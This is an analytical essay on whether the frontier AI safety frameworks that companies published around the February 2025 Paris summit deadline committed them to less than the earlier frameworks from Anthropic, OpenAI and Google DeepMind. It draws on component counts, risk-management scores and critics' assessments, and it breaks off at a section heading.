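# Whether frontier AI safety frameworks written for government deadlines were thinner than earlier ones

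## Safety frameworks, the Seoul promise and the groups compared

A frontier AI safety framework is a company's published policy for assessing and limiting severe risks from its most capable AI models. Anthropic published the first one in September 2023, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind followed within eight months. In May 2024, at an international AI summit in Seoul, sixteen companies promised to have a framework in place by the next summit, held in Paris in February 2025. Seven companies published their first framework around that date. Do those seven documents commit their companies to less than the earlier ones did? If so, did the deadline cause this, or would the same companies have written thin documents anyway?

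The frameworks address very large risks. In version 1.0 of its framework, Anthropic (2023) defined catastrophic risk as large-scale devastation, such as thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, that an AI model directly causes and that would not have happened without it. Three dangers recur across the frameworks, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025): help with building biological weapons, automated cyberattacks, and AI systems that speed up AI research itself. (METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, proposed such policies in 2023.) Some companies also cover models that copy themselves from server to server or deceive their developers.

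*A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* (Alaga, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) describes four parts of a typical framework. The company explains how its models could lead to a catastrophe, how it gathers evidence about what a model can do, which safeguards it will apply at a given level of capability, and how it will ensure it follows its own policy. If-then rules connect these parts, as in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023). OpenAI graded its models as low, medium, high or critical risk, both before and after safeguards, in four categories: cybersecurity; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; persuasion; and the model's ability to act autonomously. If the grade after safeguards was above medium, OpenAI would not deploy the model. If it was above high, OpenAI would not develop it further. A grade of high or critical before safeguards also required security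 measures to keep the model from being stolen.

The "if" half of such a rule is a capability threshold, a stated level of model ability that triggers stronger safeguards or a halt. Because the company writes both halves before it has a dangerous model, outsiders can later compare what it did with what it said. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) bases its definition on developers committing in advance to safety measures that apply once a model crosses a specific threshold.

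A document can have all four parts and still commit its company to very little, so it helps to separate form from substance. Form is the presence of the expected components, such as thresholds, safeguards and a section on governance. Substance is how far those components commit the company to something specific that an outsider could check. For example, Albergotti (2024) reported in *Google DeepMind launches new framework to assess the dangers of AI models* that Google DeepMind's first framework described re-testing models whenever the computing power used in training grew six-fold, and after every three months of fine-tuning. An auditor with the training records could check that. A promise to re-test models "as appropriate" would also address timing, but it would give the auditor nothing specific to check. Wording like this, which leaves the company free not to act, is discretionary language.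 Here, a thin framework means one that has the form but little of the substance, and length is a poor guide to which frameworks are thin.

### What the companies promised at Seoul

The UK and Republic of Korea governments announced the promise on 21 May 2024 in *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). The sixteen original signatories were Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google, IBM, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral AI, Naver, OpenAI, Samsung Electronics, the Technology Innovation Institute, xAI and Zhipu AI. They agreed to publish "a safety framework focused on severe risks" by the next summit, in France. The deadline set in Seoul therefore fell at the Paris summit of 10–11 February 2025, a little under nine months later. The Midas Project (2025), a watchdog nonprofit that tracked the promise, treated 10 February as the last day. Companies that already had a framework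 did not have to publish another, since the UK government wrote in *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*, when the Seoul summit closed, that developers would publish "unless they have already done so".

The signatories' commitments are set out in eight numbered paragraphs, most of them about managing risk. Each company would assess the risks of its frontier models across their life cycle, including before deployment. It would set thresholds beyond which a severe risk would be intolerable without adequate safeguards, explain how it chose them, and give specific examples of situations that would cross them. It would describe the safeguards that keep risk below the thresholds, including security for the weights of unreleased models. (Weights are the numbers that make up a trained model, and anyone who steals them has the model.) It would also say what it would do if a model reached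 a threshold anyway. The strongest commitment is "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if safeguards cannot keep the risk below the thresholds.

The remaining promises concern accountability and openness. Signatories would assign roles, responsibilities and sufficient resources for keeping the earlier promises, and would continually review those arrangements. They would also tell the public how they were implementing their promises and explain how governments, academics, civil society and the public take part in assessing their risks and frameworks.

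All of this was voluntary, and the companies kept a great deal of room:

- **The thresholds.** Each company sets its own. It may define them by model capabilities, by estimates of risk, by the safeguards in place, by the setting in which people use the model, or by other relevant factors.
- **The meaning of "severe".** The text has no figure for deaths or damage.
- **Testing and consultation.** The phrase "as appropriate" occurs four times in the eight paragraphs. It qualifies assessment before and during training, the use of results from internal and outside evaluations, consultation with home governments on thresholds, and the private sharing of details with them.
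- **Openness.** A company may withhold information that would increase risk, or sensitive commercial information if the harm of releasing it outweighs the benefit to society. It must explain how outsiders take part "if at all".
- **Later changes.** A company may change its approach, provided that it says so publicly and gives its reasons.

The Seoul text specifies no reviewer, penalty or minimum level of detail, but it does require substance as well as form. It calls for worked examples of intolerable risk, and a line near the end says that it "should be possible to assess whether thresholds have been breached". A framework with no checkable threshold therefore falls short of the text, regardless of what earlier frameworks contained.

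The scope of the promise was looser. The commitments apply to frontier AI, which the two governments defined as general-purpose models that "match or exceed" the capabilities of the most advanced ones. A company can read that definition as excluding it. *Frontier AI Risk Assessment* (Simkin, Pope and colleagues, 2025), NVIDIA's framework as revised in August 2025, states that NVIDIA is not currently developing frontier models. Its definition is also narrower than the Seoul one, since a model has to exceed the most advanced models in existence rather than just match them. On that reading, most of the framework's provisions for frontier models describe a hypothetical product.

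### Who published, and when

METR counted twelve companies that had published a framework by March 2025. The table groups them by whether their first version came out before the Seoul summit, between the summit and the end of 2024, or after 2024.

| Group | Company | Framework | First published |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | Anthropic | Responsible Scaling Policy | 19 September 2023 |
| Early | OpenAI | Preparedness Framework (Beta) | 18 December 2023 |
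| Early | Google DeepMind | Frontier Safety Framework | 17 May 2024 |
| Interim | Magic | AGI Readiness Policy | July 2024 |
| Interim | Naver | AI Safety Framework | 2024, after the Seoul summit |
| Deadline | G42 | Frontier AI Safety Framework | February 2025 |
| Deadline | Meta | Frontier AI Framework | February 2025 |
| Deadline | Cohere | Secure AI Frontier Model Framework | February 2025 |
| Deadline | Microsoft | Frontier Governance Framework | February 2025 |
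| Deadline | Amazon | Frontier Model Safety Framework | February 2025 |
| Deadline | xAI | Risk Management Framework (Draft) | February 2025 |
| Deadline | NVIDIA | Frontier AI Risk Assessment | By March 2025, apparently after the summit |

Naver is a South Korean internet company, G42 is an AI group from the United Arab Emirates, Cohere is a Canadian developer of language models for businesses, and Magic is an American start-up that builds coding models.

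Google DeepMind's framework only just counts as early. *Introducing the Frontier Safety Framework* (Dragan, King and Dafoe, 2024) announced it on Friday 17 May 2024, four days before the two governments announced the commitments, and the summit may have hurried it. A reader who posted *DeepMind Frontier Safety Framework* on the Effective Altruism Forum found it very short and hoped that the company was "rushing to get something out before the AI Seoul Summit". This was an outsider's guess, not evidence of the company's motive. If the guess is right, one of the three early frameworks was also written with a government event in view. The other two companies were not cut off from governments either. The UK had asked companies for their safety policies in 2023, and Anthropic's *Responsible Capability Scaling* is a response to that request.

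NVIDIA seems to have published its framework some time after the others in the deadline group, and probably after the summit. An earlier version of METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, an online index of these documents, included xAI's draft but listed NVIDIA among the signatories that had not published one. METR's March 2025 report includes NVIDIA's framework. An index can lag behind events, so the timing is uncertain. NVIDIA still belongs in the deadline group because it was responding to the same promise within weeks of the same date.

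For the rest of that group, the month is more certain than the exact day. Amazon's document has "2-7-final-2-9" in its file name, which suggests the text was finished on 7 February and edited again on 9 February, the day before the summit. The copy of xAI's draft that METR cited is dated 20 February, though an earlier copy may have been online. These dates don't show that the writing was rushed, since companies often finish long projects on the last permitted day.

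Magic's framework is poor evidence about documents written to a deadline, because the company published it in July 2024, well before the deadline and before the UK government listed Magic as a signatory. Magic was not among the sixteen companies at Seoul, and the government added further signatories to its official page on 7 February 2025, three days before the Paris summit. In the 2024 edition of its report on common elements, METR analysed only the three early frameworks and mentioned Magic's in a footnote as another relevant policy.

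Two of the early companies had also revised their frameworks before the Paris summit. Anthropic moved to version 2.0 in October 2024, and Google DeepMind (2025) issued its own version 2.0 on 4 February 2025, six days before the summit. OpenAI (2025) had made no revision and, in an update for the summit dated 7 February, pointed to the framework it had published in December 2023. A comparison of the frameworks in place in February 2025 therefore compares seven first attempts with two revised frameworks and one unrevised one.

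### The signatories without a framework

Twenty companies signed in the end: the original sixteen, and four more that the UK government listed later (01.AI, Magic, MiniMax and NVIDIA). Eight of the twenty have no place in the table. According to the later state of METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, six had published no framework at all:

- 01.AI
- Inflection AI
- MiniMax
- Mistral AI
- the Technology Innovation Institute, a state research body in Abu Dhabi
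- Zhipu AI

Of the other two, IBM summarised the AI governance practices it already had, without a framework for managing severe risks, and Samsung published a safety framework for AI that runs on its own devices. METR called these "similar documents" in its March 2025 report but did not count them among the twelve.

Of the original sixteen companies, to which the deadline applied from the start, three already had frameworks. Of the thirteen that still had to publish one, seven did (Naver in 2024 and six others around the deadline), two published a substitute and four published nothing. The Midas Project applied a stricter standard and reported on 19 February 2025 that ten of the sixteen had not publicly fulfilled every component of the promise. Its ten include Meta and xAI, which had published, as well as Mistral AI, which had not.

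These gaps affect any comparison of the groups, because the deadline group includes only companies that published something. If the four companies that published nothing had produced a few perfunctory pages in February 2025, the group's average would probably look worse, even though there would have been more frameworks. The comparison of documents therefore has to stay separate from the record of which companies kept their promises.

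### How to measure thinness

The simplest method is to list the expected components and check which frameworks include them. METR does this with nine components, including capability thresholds, protection for model weights, conditions for halting deployment and development, the timing of evaluations, and accountability. This measures a framework's form, and METR warns in its index that listing a document does not mean endorsing its substance.

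Alaga and colleagues proposed grading the quality of safety frameworks on seven criteria, supported by 21 more concrete indicators. Each criterion receives one of six grades, from A ("gold standard") to F ("substandard"). The grade reflects how fully the framework satisfies the criterion, how much room for improvement remains, and whether the effort matches the stakes.

| Question | Criterion | What graders ask |
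|---|---|---|
| Would the framework work if the company followed it? | Credibility | How likely is it to keep risks to an acceptable level? |
| | Robustness | Does it account for uncertainty? |
| Will the company follow it? | Feasibility | How hard are the commitments to meet? |
| | Compliance | How likely is the company to comply? |
| | Empowerment | Do the people who implement it have the power to do so? |
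| Can outsiders gain confidence in it? | Transparency | Can they understand the commitments and the reasons for them? |
| | External scrutiny | Do third parties examine it? |

Graders could apply the rubric through surveys of independent researchers, audits with access to confidential material, or Delphi studies, in which experts grade, discuss their reasons at a workshop and then grade again. The paper includes a sample table of grades for invented frameworks, but its three authors did not grade any real company.

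A company that promises almost nothing will find its promises easy to keep, so a thin framework could earn good grades on the rubric for feasibility and compliance while failing on credibility and transparency. The rubric is therefore best used one criterion at a time. Alaga and colleagues do not weight the criteria against one another, and they list this among the rubric's limitations, along with the difficulty of measuring many criteria objectively.

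Scores for all twelve companies come from SaferAI, a nonprofit that rates AI developers' risk management. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored each framework against 65 weighted criteria, 780 judgements in all. They adapted the criteria from industries such as aviation, nuclear power and finance, and sorted them into four dimensions:

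- **Risk identification**: how the company finds known and unknown risks and models the way they could lead to harm.
- **Risk analysis and evaluation**: whether it states a risk tolerance (the greatest risk, in likelihood and severity, that it will accept) and turns that into measurable thresholds.
- **Risk treatment**: which safeguards it specifies, and how it checks that they work.
- **Risk governance**: who decides, who oversees and audits the decisions, and what the company publishes.

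Scorers marked each criterion at 0, 10, 25, 50, 75, 90 or 100%. A criterion gets 0 if the framework never mentions it, 25 if the treatment is partial with few details, and 100 if the treatment leaves nothing to improve. Firm wording such as "we will" scores higher than discretionary wording such as "we may consider". The weighted marks give a score for each of four dimensions, which count equally towards the total. Anthropic's dimension scores of 26, 21, 41 and 49%, for example, average 34%.

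That 34% is the highest of the twelve totals, and Cohere's 8% is the lowest. The benchmark is deliberately demanding because Stelling and colleagues wanted to know how far AI companies are from industries with decades of practice. A company that copied the best of the twelve companies' provisions for each criterion would still score only 54%. The totals are more useful for comparing companies than for judging whether any framework passes.

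SaferAI's method comes closer to measuring substance than a count of components does, mainly because it penalises vague wording and looks for detail. But it scores only the text of the framework, so a company with strong internal practices and a sparse document will score too low, and one that writes well and ignores what it wrote will score too high. Stelling and colleagues also reward the presence of a commitment without judging whether it is a good one. A company could set a precise capability threshold far above the level of real danger and still earn the points. Looking only at frameworks also changes the ranking. Meta scores one percentage point above Google DeepMind here (21% against 20%), whereas AI Lab Watch, which rates a wider range of safety work, gave Google DeepMind 20% and Meta 5%. SaferAI's narrower scope is right for a question about documents, but its results shouldn't be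 read as a ranking of how safely the companies behave.

Scoring involved judgement at every step. One researcher scored the first three dimensions, another scored governance, and two more reviewed the results for consistency. The choice between a 25 and a 50 can still be subjective, so differences of a point or two in the totals are too small to matter. To their credit, Stelling and colleagues publish the quotation and reasoning behind every mark, so anyone who disagrees can recalculate the totals.

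The scorers also disclose a conflict of interest. SaferAI helped to write G42's framework, which has the best score in the deadline group, at 24%. The most likely explanation is innocent, namely that people who know the benchmark helped to draft a document that does well on it. Even so, the group's best result comes from the one company that had the scorers' help, so any average for the group should be calculated both with and without G42.

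The most serious limit for a question about first versions is that Stelling and colleagues scored the frameworks in force in late 2025, and updated their marks when companies revised during the assessment. For Anthropic they used version 2.2, from May 2025, which according to METR's version history was the fourth text in the series, published twenty months after the first. METR's December 2025 list of current frameworks shows that OpenAI and Google DeepMind had also moved on to later versions by then. Among the deadline companies, xAI had replaced its draft and NVIDIA had revised its text, both in August 2025. The early companies had had longer to improve or weaken their documents. SaferAI's criteria also resemble parts of the Code of Practice that accompanies the European Union's AI Act, so a company that revised its framework with that code in mind may have gained points as a result. The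 scores are therefore a better guide to how the companies compared in late 2025 than to how their original documents compared. Finding out what a company committed to in September 2023 or February 2025 requires reading the first versions.

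## The case that deadline frameworks were thinner

Most of the people who reviewed the new frameworks in February 2025 thought little of them. None of them set out a complete argument about the deadline, but their complaints, together with a count that METR published the following month, support one:

1. The expected components spread. METR found most of the components of the first three frameworks in most of the nine that followed.
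2. The new documents committed their companies to little. Zach Stein-Perlman, who writes the website AI Lab Watch, called them "all vague and weak".
3. The deadline therefore spread the form of a safety framework more than its substance.

There was reason from the start to expect thinner frameworks. On the day of the Seoul announcement, Stein-Perlman (2024) wrote in *New voluntary commitments (AI Seoul Summit)* that part of him thought the pledge was the best possible, short of every company adopting one specific policy. But he noticed that people paid "almost no attention" to what the existing documents said or whether companies followed them. They mostly remarked that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had safety plans and other companies didn't. If he was right, a company could get most of the credit by publishing any framework, however vague.

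### How far the components spread

The first edition of METR's report on common elements, from August 2024, covered three companies and listed eight elements that their frameworks shared. For the March 2025 edition, METR split one element in two (halting deployment and halting development) and checked all twelve frameworks for the resulting nine. Regrouped by date of first publication, its results look like this:

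| Component | All 12 | Early (3) | Interim (2) | Deadline (7) | Deadline companies without it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability thresholds | 9 | 3 | 1 | 5 | Cohere, NVIDIA |
| Security for model weights | 11 | 3 | 1 | 7 | None |
| Safeguards on deployed models | 11 | 3 | 2 | 6 | Cohere |
| Conditions for halting deployment | 8 | 3 | 1 | 4 | Cohere, xAI, NVIDIA |
| Conditions for halting development | 7 | 3 | 1 | 3 | Cohere, Amazon, xAI, NVIDIA |
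| Tests that bring out a model's full abilities | 7 | 3 | 0 | 4 | Cohere, xAI, NVIDIA |
| Timing and frequency of tests | 9 | 3 | 2 | 4 | Meta, Cohere, NVIDIA |
| Accountability | 10 | 3 | 2 | 5 | xAI, NVIDIA |
| A policy for updates | 12 | 3 | 2 | 7 | None |

The early companies' perfect record means little, because METR based its list on what those three frameworks had in common. The deadline column is more informative. METR found 45 of a possible 63 components, or 71%, across the seven frameworks. G42 and Microsoft had all nine components, Meta and Amazon had eight each, xAI had five, and Cohere and NVIDIA had three each.

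The first premise is therefore true of four deadline companies and doubtful for the other three. Cohere's and NVIDIA's documents lacked most of the expected headings, not just the content under them. Cohere's framework was also partly about different risks. METR lists the risks it covers as malware, child sexual exploitation, illegal discrimination and insecure code, which endanger Cohere's business customers and the public but are mostly not the kind of catastrophe the Seoul text was meant to address.

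It also takes little to be included in METR's table. For three of the nine components (full testing, accountability and updates), METR's definition requires only an intention. METR lists xAI in the row for thresholds because of a draft that describes thresholds and procedures that "could be used" to manage risk. METR was describing what the documents had in common and did not claim to measure how firm they were, so its count can support the first premise but has almost no bearing on the second.

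Even counting components involves some judgement. In its December 2025 edition, METR found 50 of the 63 components in the deadline companies' frameworks, and it now credited all twelve companies with accountability. Some of the increase came from new versions of the frameworks. But METR also newly credited Cohere with safeguards on deployed models and Meta with a schedule for tests, and its online index gave no revision date for either company's document. METR may have read the same text more generously the second time.

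### What the critics objected to

In the week of the Paris summit, Stein-Perlman wrote on the forum LessWrong that the new frameworks were "basically like" a hypothetical "maximally lazy" policy, which a company writes to look responsible without changing anything it does. He calls these documents responsible scaling policies, after Anthropic's, and divides them into four parts: thresholds, a method of testing whether a model has reached them, a plan for what happens then, and accountability. In the lazy version, the thresholds are vague or extremely high, the tests are poor or unspecified, the plan amounts to a promise to make the model safe, and nobody holds the company to it.

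His notes cover four of the seven deadline companies:

| Company | Main complaints | What he gave it credit for |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Promises robust testing but names no tests; says little about what follows a dangerous result; no real accountability | Takes security seriously, though without enough detail |
| Meta | High, vague thresholds; vague tests and responses; no accountability | Suggests it would keep back the weights of a dangerous model |
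| Amazon | High, vague thresholds; vague tests and safeguards; no real accountability | Lists its current security practices |
| xAI | A draft for models not yet in development; cheap tests, such as multiple-choice questions | Would state its thresholds as test results |

He also found nothing in the Microsoft, Meta and Amazon documents about alignment (whether a model pursues the goals its developers intend) or about models that a company uses only internally.

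Stein-Perlman explained what would have satisfied him. On misuse, for instance, he wanted a company to say how it would know that its safeguards were good enough. It could have skilled testers try to get dangerous help from the protected model, and count the safeguards as adequate only if the testers failed or if success took so much work that the model would be useless to a criminal. He also wanted the company to let an outside auditor review its tests and framework and comment on them publicly.

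The verdict has two weaknesses. Stein-Perlman's notes don't support the word "all", because they leave out G42, the deadline company that later scored best with SaferAI. He also partly withdrew his criticism of xAI after a reader challenged him, apologising for "sloppiness" about its tests and thresholds and saying that the example thresholds for misuse seemed "very reasonably low". He still worried that xAI would run a benchmark on a model trained to refuse, see it refuse, and conclude that the safeguards worked. *Weekly Roundup (February 12, 2025)* (2025), from the newsletter Asimov's Addendum, had already called xAI "commendably specific" about its benchmarks and said that this made outside auditing easier. xAI's draft was more specific than Stein-Perlman first allowed, but it did not commit xAI to using the benchmarks it named.

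In its table, METR credited Microsoft, Meta and Amazon with accountability, but Stein-Perlman found no meaningful accountability in any of the three. Both judgements are reasonable. A sentence about internal oversight is enough for METR's count, while Stein-Perlman was looking for someone outside the company who could tell whether it had done what it said. This is the clearest evidence that deadline frameworks were thinner, since it shows that they could include a component without giving it substance.

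Tyler Johnston, the executive director of The Midas Project, objected to a clause in Meta's framework and another in Google DeepMind's. Meta promises to protect a dangerous model from hacking and theft as far as is "technically feasible and commercially practicable". Johnston thought "commercially practicable" made the promise meaningless, since a company can always find that a costly precaution is not practicable. Google DeepMind describes some safeguards as recommendations to the whole industry, and warns that its own adoption of the framework's protocols may depend on whether others adopt similar ones.

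Johnston asked sarcastically whether he had missed a line in the Seoul commitments that let companies drop their promises when competitors did worse or when money was at stake. The commitments contain no such exception for safeguards, though they let companies keep commercial secrets and revise their approach openly. But his description of Meta's clause is too broad. The clause qualifies only one safeguard, the protection against theft, and METR quotes a separate passage in which Meta says it will stop development if a model reaches its critical threshold and the risk "cannot be mitigated".

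The Center for AI Policy's *Meta’s Frontier AI Framework* (2025), published on 6 February, objected that a model reaches Meta's thresholds only if it would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe, and that Meta doesn't explain "uniquely". If a rival's model or a small group of experts could do the same thing, the threshold might never apply. The model must also have every ability the attack requires, so a model that helped with only one crucial step would not count. The Center for AI Policy, which campaigned for binding AI safety rules in the United States, added that Meta considers only deliberate misuse, not what an AI agent might do by itself.

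METR's list of the dangers each company covers shows that Meta was not alone in this last omission. All three early frameworks cover models that can act autonomously or automate AI research. Among the deadline companies, only Microsoft, Amazon and xAI address autonomy, automated AI research or loss of control as dangers in their own right. As a group, then, the deadline frameworks were thinner in coverage.

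### The Midas Project's grades

On 10 February 2025, the day the promise fell due, Johnston launched the Seoul Commitment Tracker, a set of report cards for the sixteen original signatories. The grades reflect the quality of each company's written commitments and, where there was evidence, how far the company had carried them out. Johnston asked readers not to take the grades too seriously and described them as "one opinionated take".

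The Midas Project gave its highest grade, a B-, to Anthropic, and gave six organisations an F. It found that ten companies had missed some component of the promise. According to *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025) from ITU, the United Nations agency for telecommunications, the tracker found that four of these had met the commitments in part and six had fallen short, while six other companies had met them in full.

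Six of the original signatories had published nothing or only a substitute, and they were probably among the ten that failed. If so, the ten failures are weaker evidence of thin documents than they look, because more than half of those companies had no framework to judge. In that case, the six companies that passed were all among the ten signatories with frameworks. At most three of the six were early companies and one was Naver, so at least two deadline companies must have met every component in The Midas Project's own judgement.

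A company could evidently meet every component and still get a mediocre grade, since none got more than a B-. The Midas Project found the thresholds vague and incomplete at every company, and named OpenAI and Microsoft as examples. Johnston wrote that people had hoped such policies would lead companies to compete on safety and to try out different practices that regulators could later turn into rules. Instead, he wrote, "most of the diversity between policies here is in how vague they can be". His criticism is close to the claim that deadline frameworks were thinner, but he was also writing about the early companies.

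### The same faults in the early frameworks

The second premise covers only the deadline frameworks. To show that they were thinner, the critics would also have to find more substance in the earlier ones, and they found only a little.

In his post, Stein-Perlman compares the deadline frameworks directly with earlier ones and calls some aspects of some older policies "slightly better". He considered Anthropic's acceptable apart from its weak accountability and its lack of safeguards above AI Safety Level 3, the second of the levels that Anthropic had then specified in detail. He found OpenAI's "similarly vague" on thresholds, tests and responses, with no accountability. In his view, Google DeepMind's was not really a commitment, included little about when the company would run tests, and recommended low levels of security, though he liked its attention to models that deceive their developers.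 When he listed what he liked in existing policies, he named only these three companies, mostly in lukewarm terms. He therefore saw a difference between the groups, but it came largely from Anthropic. Comparing OpenAI's framework with Microsoft's would have given the argument very little support.

Google DeepMind's conditional clause is hard to attribute to the deadline. Johnston found it in version 2.0, which the company issued just before the Paris summit, but Google DeepMind was an early company that already had a framework and did not need to publish another. Its clause is also the broadest escape clause that Johnston quoted. It potentially makes all of the framework's protocols depend on competitors, while Meta's clause applies to one safeguard.

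A second set of grades shows a similar overlap. In July 2025, reviewers for the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Report Summer 2025* (2025) gave Anthropic and OpenAI a C for their safety frameworks and gave Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI a D+, so Google DeepMind, an early company, tied with two deadline companies. A year later, the institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) put all three early companies ahead, with Google DeepMind at C, Meta at C- and xAI at D, but the documents had changed by then. In December 2025, Stelling and colleagues criticized the whole field for vague commitments, which make it hard to predict what a company will decide or to tell whether it has kept its word.

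These critics also give less independent support than their number suggests. Johnston runs The Midas Project, so his posts and its grades are nearly one opinion. The Center for AI Policy used Meta's framework to argue that self-governance is insufficient, a position it already held. The critics' quotations from the documents are easy to check, so the argument should rest more on those than on letter grades.

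The evidence supports a narrower claim than the one at the start. As a group, the deadline frameworks had fewer of the components and covered fewer dangers, and none of these critics ranked one above Anthropic's. The evidence does not show a general drop from firm documents to vague ones. The third step also makes a causal claim, and only half of it has support here. The Center for AI Policy noted that Meta was not entirely free to choose whether to publish, because it had made a promise in Seoul. That is a good reason to think Meta wrote its framework because of the deadline, but none of these critics tried to establish whether it would have written a firmer one otherwise.

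## The case that deadline frameworks were a gain and often no vaguer

In *Ten Takes on the Paris AI Action Summit*, AI analyst and forecaster Peter Wildeford singled out the new commitments from Meta, Amazon, Microsoft and xAI for praise. He called it "an important milestone" that every top company investing billions of dollars in AI now had a voluntary commitment, and he gave the summit much of the credit.

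Later in the same article, Wildeford wrote that companies' commitments were "still mostly lacking in detail". He said they needed clear thresholds, a way to notice when a model reached one, and a plan for responding. Stein-Perlman had complained of almost the same gaps. They mainly disagreed about whether to compare the documents with a strong policy, as Stein-Perlman did, or with what the companies had promised before, as Wildeford did.

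### Compared with having no framework

Before 2025, Meta, Amazon and Microsoft had no safety framework, so judging their first attempts against Anthropic's is arguably unfair. All three had, however, accepted voluntary commitments at the White House in July 2023, along with Anthropic, Google, Inflection AI and OpenAI. These included testing models before release, protecting unreleased weights and reporting publicly on what their models could do. All three also answered the UK government's request for safety policies later that year. But the White House commitments had no capability thresholds and no promise to halt. In September 2024, Alaga and colleagues counted only four safety frameworks, from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Magic.

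xAI started from even less. In October 2024 SaferAI released its first ratings of AI companies' risk management, and xAI scored 0 out of 5. According to Chow (2024), in *Some Top AI Labs Have 'Very Weak' Risk Management, Study Finds*, the reason was that xAI had barely published anything on the subject. SaferAI's founder, Siméon Campos, hoped that it would publish something within six months. xAI's draft appeared in less than five.

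Grades from before and after the deadline give a rough idea of how much the new documents added. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index 2024* (2024) came out two months before the Paris summit, and the institute's next edition followed in July 2025. These are the grades for safety frameworks alone:

| Company | December 2024 | July 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | D+ | C |
| OpenAI | D- | C |
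| Google DeepMind | D- | D+ |
| Meta | F | D+ |
| xAI | F | D+ |

Meta and xAI each rose three steps, from F to D+. That is a gain, but Anthropic and Google DeepMind rose two steps in the same period and OpenAI rose four. Some of the early companies had revised their frameworks in the meantime, and the reviewers may have become more generous. The grades therefore support the claim that a thin framework is better than none, but they don't show how much better.

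Some of the new promises were also more specific than a letter grade can show. Even Stein-Perlman credited Meta for suggesting that it would not release the weights of a model with dangerous capabilities, noting that, despite the loopholes, Meta "hadn't articulated that principle before". This mattered more at Meta than it would have at most companies, because Meta gave away the weights of its main models and campaigned for others to do the same. The Center for AI Policy, otherwise critical of the framework, called the admission that some models may be too dangerous to release "a refreshing concession". The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a scientific review with an advisory panel nominated by more than 30 countries and international organisations, summarises Meta's rules as no release for a high-risk model and no further development for a critical one,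 which is stricter than anything in the White House commitments.

A thin framework could still be worse than none if it reassures people without changing what the company does. This worry appeared early, when a commenter on the forum post *RSPs are pauses done right* imagined a reluctant rival publishing its own policy in a "super watered down and vague" form. METR's *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023), which helped introduce the idea, predicted a significant reduction in risk compared with "business as usual", but only from widespread adoption of high-quality policies with all the key components. Its argument for adoption therefore does not extend to a document like Cohere's, which had three of METR's nine components. METR also expected voluntary commitments to be insufficient in the end.

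Whether false reassurance did any harm depends on whether governments and the public would otherwise have demanded something stronger, and there is little sign that they would have. Mistral AI had promised a framework and published none, and Wildeford wrote that "it seems like no one cares". If a missing framework attracted so little attention at a summit in Mistral's own country, a vague one probably did not reduce pressure much. For Meta, Amazon, Microsoft and xAI, the new documents were better than no framework, but this does not show that they were as substantial as the early ones.

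### The early frameworks were unfinished too

The companies that published early presented their first versions as unfinished. OpenAI labelled its framework a beta, and Google DeepMind called its own exploratory. Anthropic's framework specified safeguards for the next level of danger and left the higher levels for later. A participant in the forum discussion *What's up with "Responsible Scaling Policies"?* called Anthropic's policy "basically an RSP IOU on the most important questions", but thought this was "probably ok-ish".

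OpenAI's framework also kept its beta label for a long time. METR (2025) still linked to the beta version in its March 2025 list of current frameworks, fifteen months after OpenAI published it, while xAI replaced its draft after six months. Critics of the deadline frameworks could reasonably object that xAI's document was provisional, but the same objection applies to OpenAI's.

The early frameworks attracted much the same criticism as the later ones. In October 2023, a month after Anthropic published the first, Campos, writing as simeon_c (2023), argued in *Responsible Scaling Policies Are Risk Management Done Wrong* that the whole approach lacked core components of basic risk management and that its design allowed companies to oversell and underdeliver. He expected it to do harm by default. A year later SaferAI rated Anthropic "moderate", at 2.2 out of 5, and both OpenAI and Google DeepMind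 "weak". Campos founded SaferAI, so the post and the ratings are not independent opinions. The ratings also covered how companies tested their models and planned for threats, not just the text of their frameworks.

Others reached similar conclusions. *Measurement challenges in AI catastrophic risk governance and safety frameworks* (2024) identified six measurement problems in carrying out the Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind frameworks. In January 2025, just before most of the deadline frameworks appeared, Matteo Pistillo (2025), in *Towards Frontier Safety Policies 'Plus'*, sorted the published criticism of those three into complaints about detail, scope and verifiability:

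- **Detail.** OpenAI's framework referred to "meaningfully improved assistance" with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, and reasonable people could disagree about when a model provides it. Anthropic was still working out which further capabilities would require its next level of safeguards.
- **Scope.** Critics wanted more kinds of risk and more levels of risk. They also wanted an account of how a model's capabilities could lead to a catastrophe.
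- **Verifiability.** The thresholds were too loose for an outsider to check, and the frameworks differed too much for anyone to check one against another.

A month later, Stein-Perlman found much the same faults in Microsoft's, Meta's and Amazon's documents. Companies without a deadline also produced documents with these faults, so the faults alone don't show that the deadline made documents thinner.

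Both groups still shared some faults in late 2025. Stelling and colleagues found that all twelve companies scored below 25% on defining a risk tolerance, and that their thresholds often used subjective words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without measurable conditions. Most companies scored near zero on looking for risks that nobody had yet identified. On some other criteria, a deadline company had the highest score of the twelve.

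A fair objection is that the early companies had nobody to copy. Alaga and colleagues expected initial frameworks to need significant improvement, and that allowance applies most naturally to the first companies to write one. A company writing in February 2025 could read at least four published frameworks, METR's list of what the first three had in common, more than a year of criticism, and the Seoul text. It had less excuse for producing something as vague as OpenAI's 2023 document.

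That objection is about how much credit the companies deserve. A vague threshold commits a company to equally little whether it was the first to write one or the tenth, so the later frameworks are not thinner for having come later. But Cohere and NVIDIA left out components that all three early companies had included, so similar vagueness does not show that their frameworks were as complete. Most of the critics who compared companies also put Anthropic ahead of the rest. Still, the criticism of 2023 and 2024 shows that Microsoft's, Meta's and Amazon's first frameworks had the same main faults as OpenAI's and Google DeepMind's.

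### Companies with less capable models

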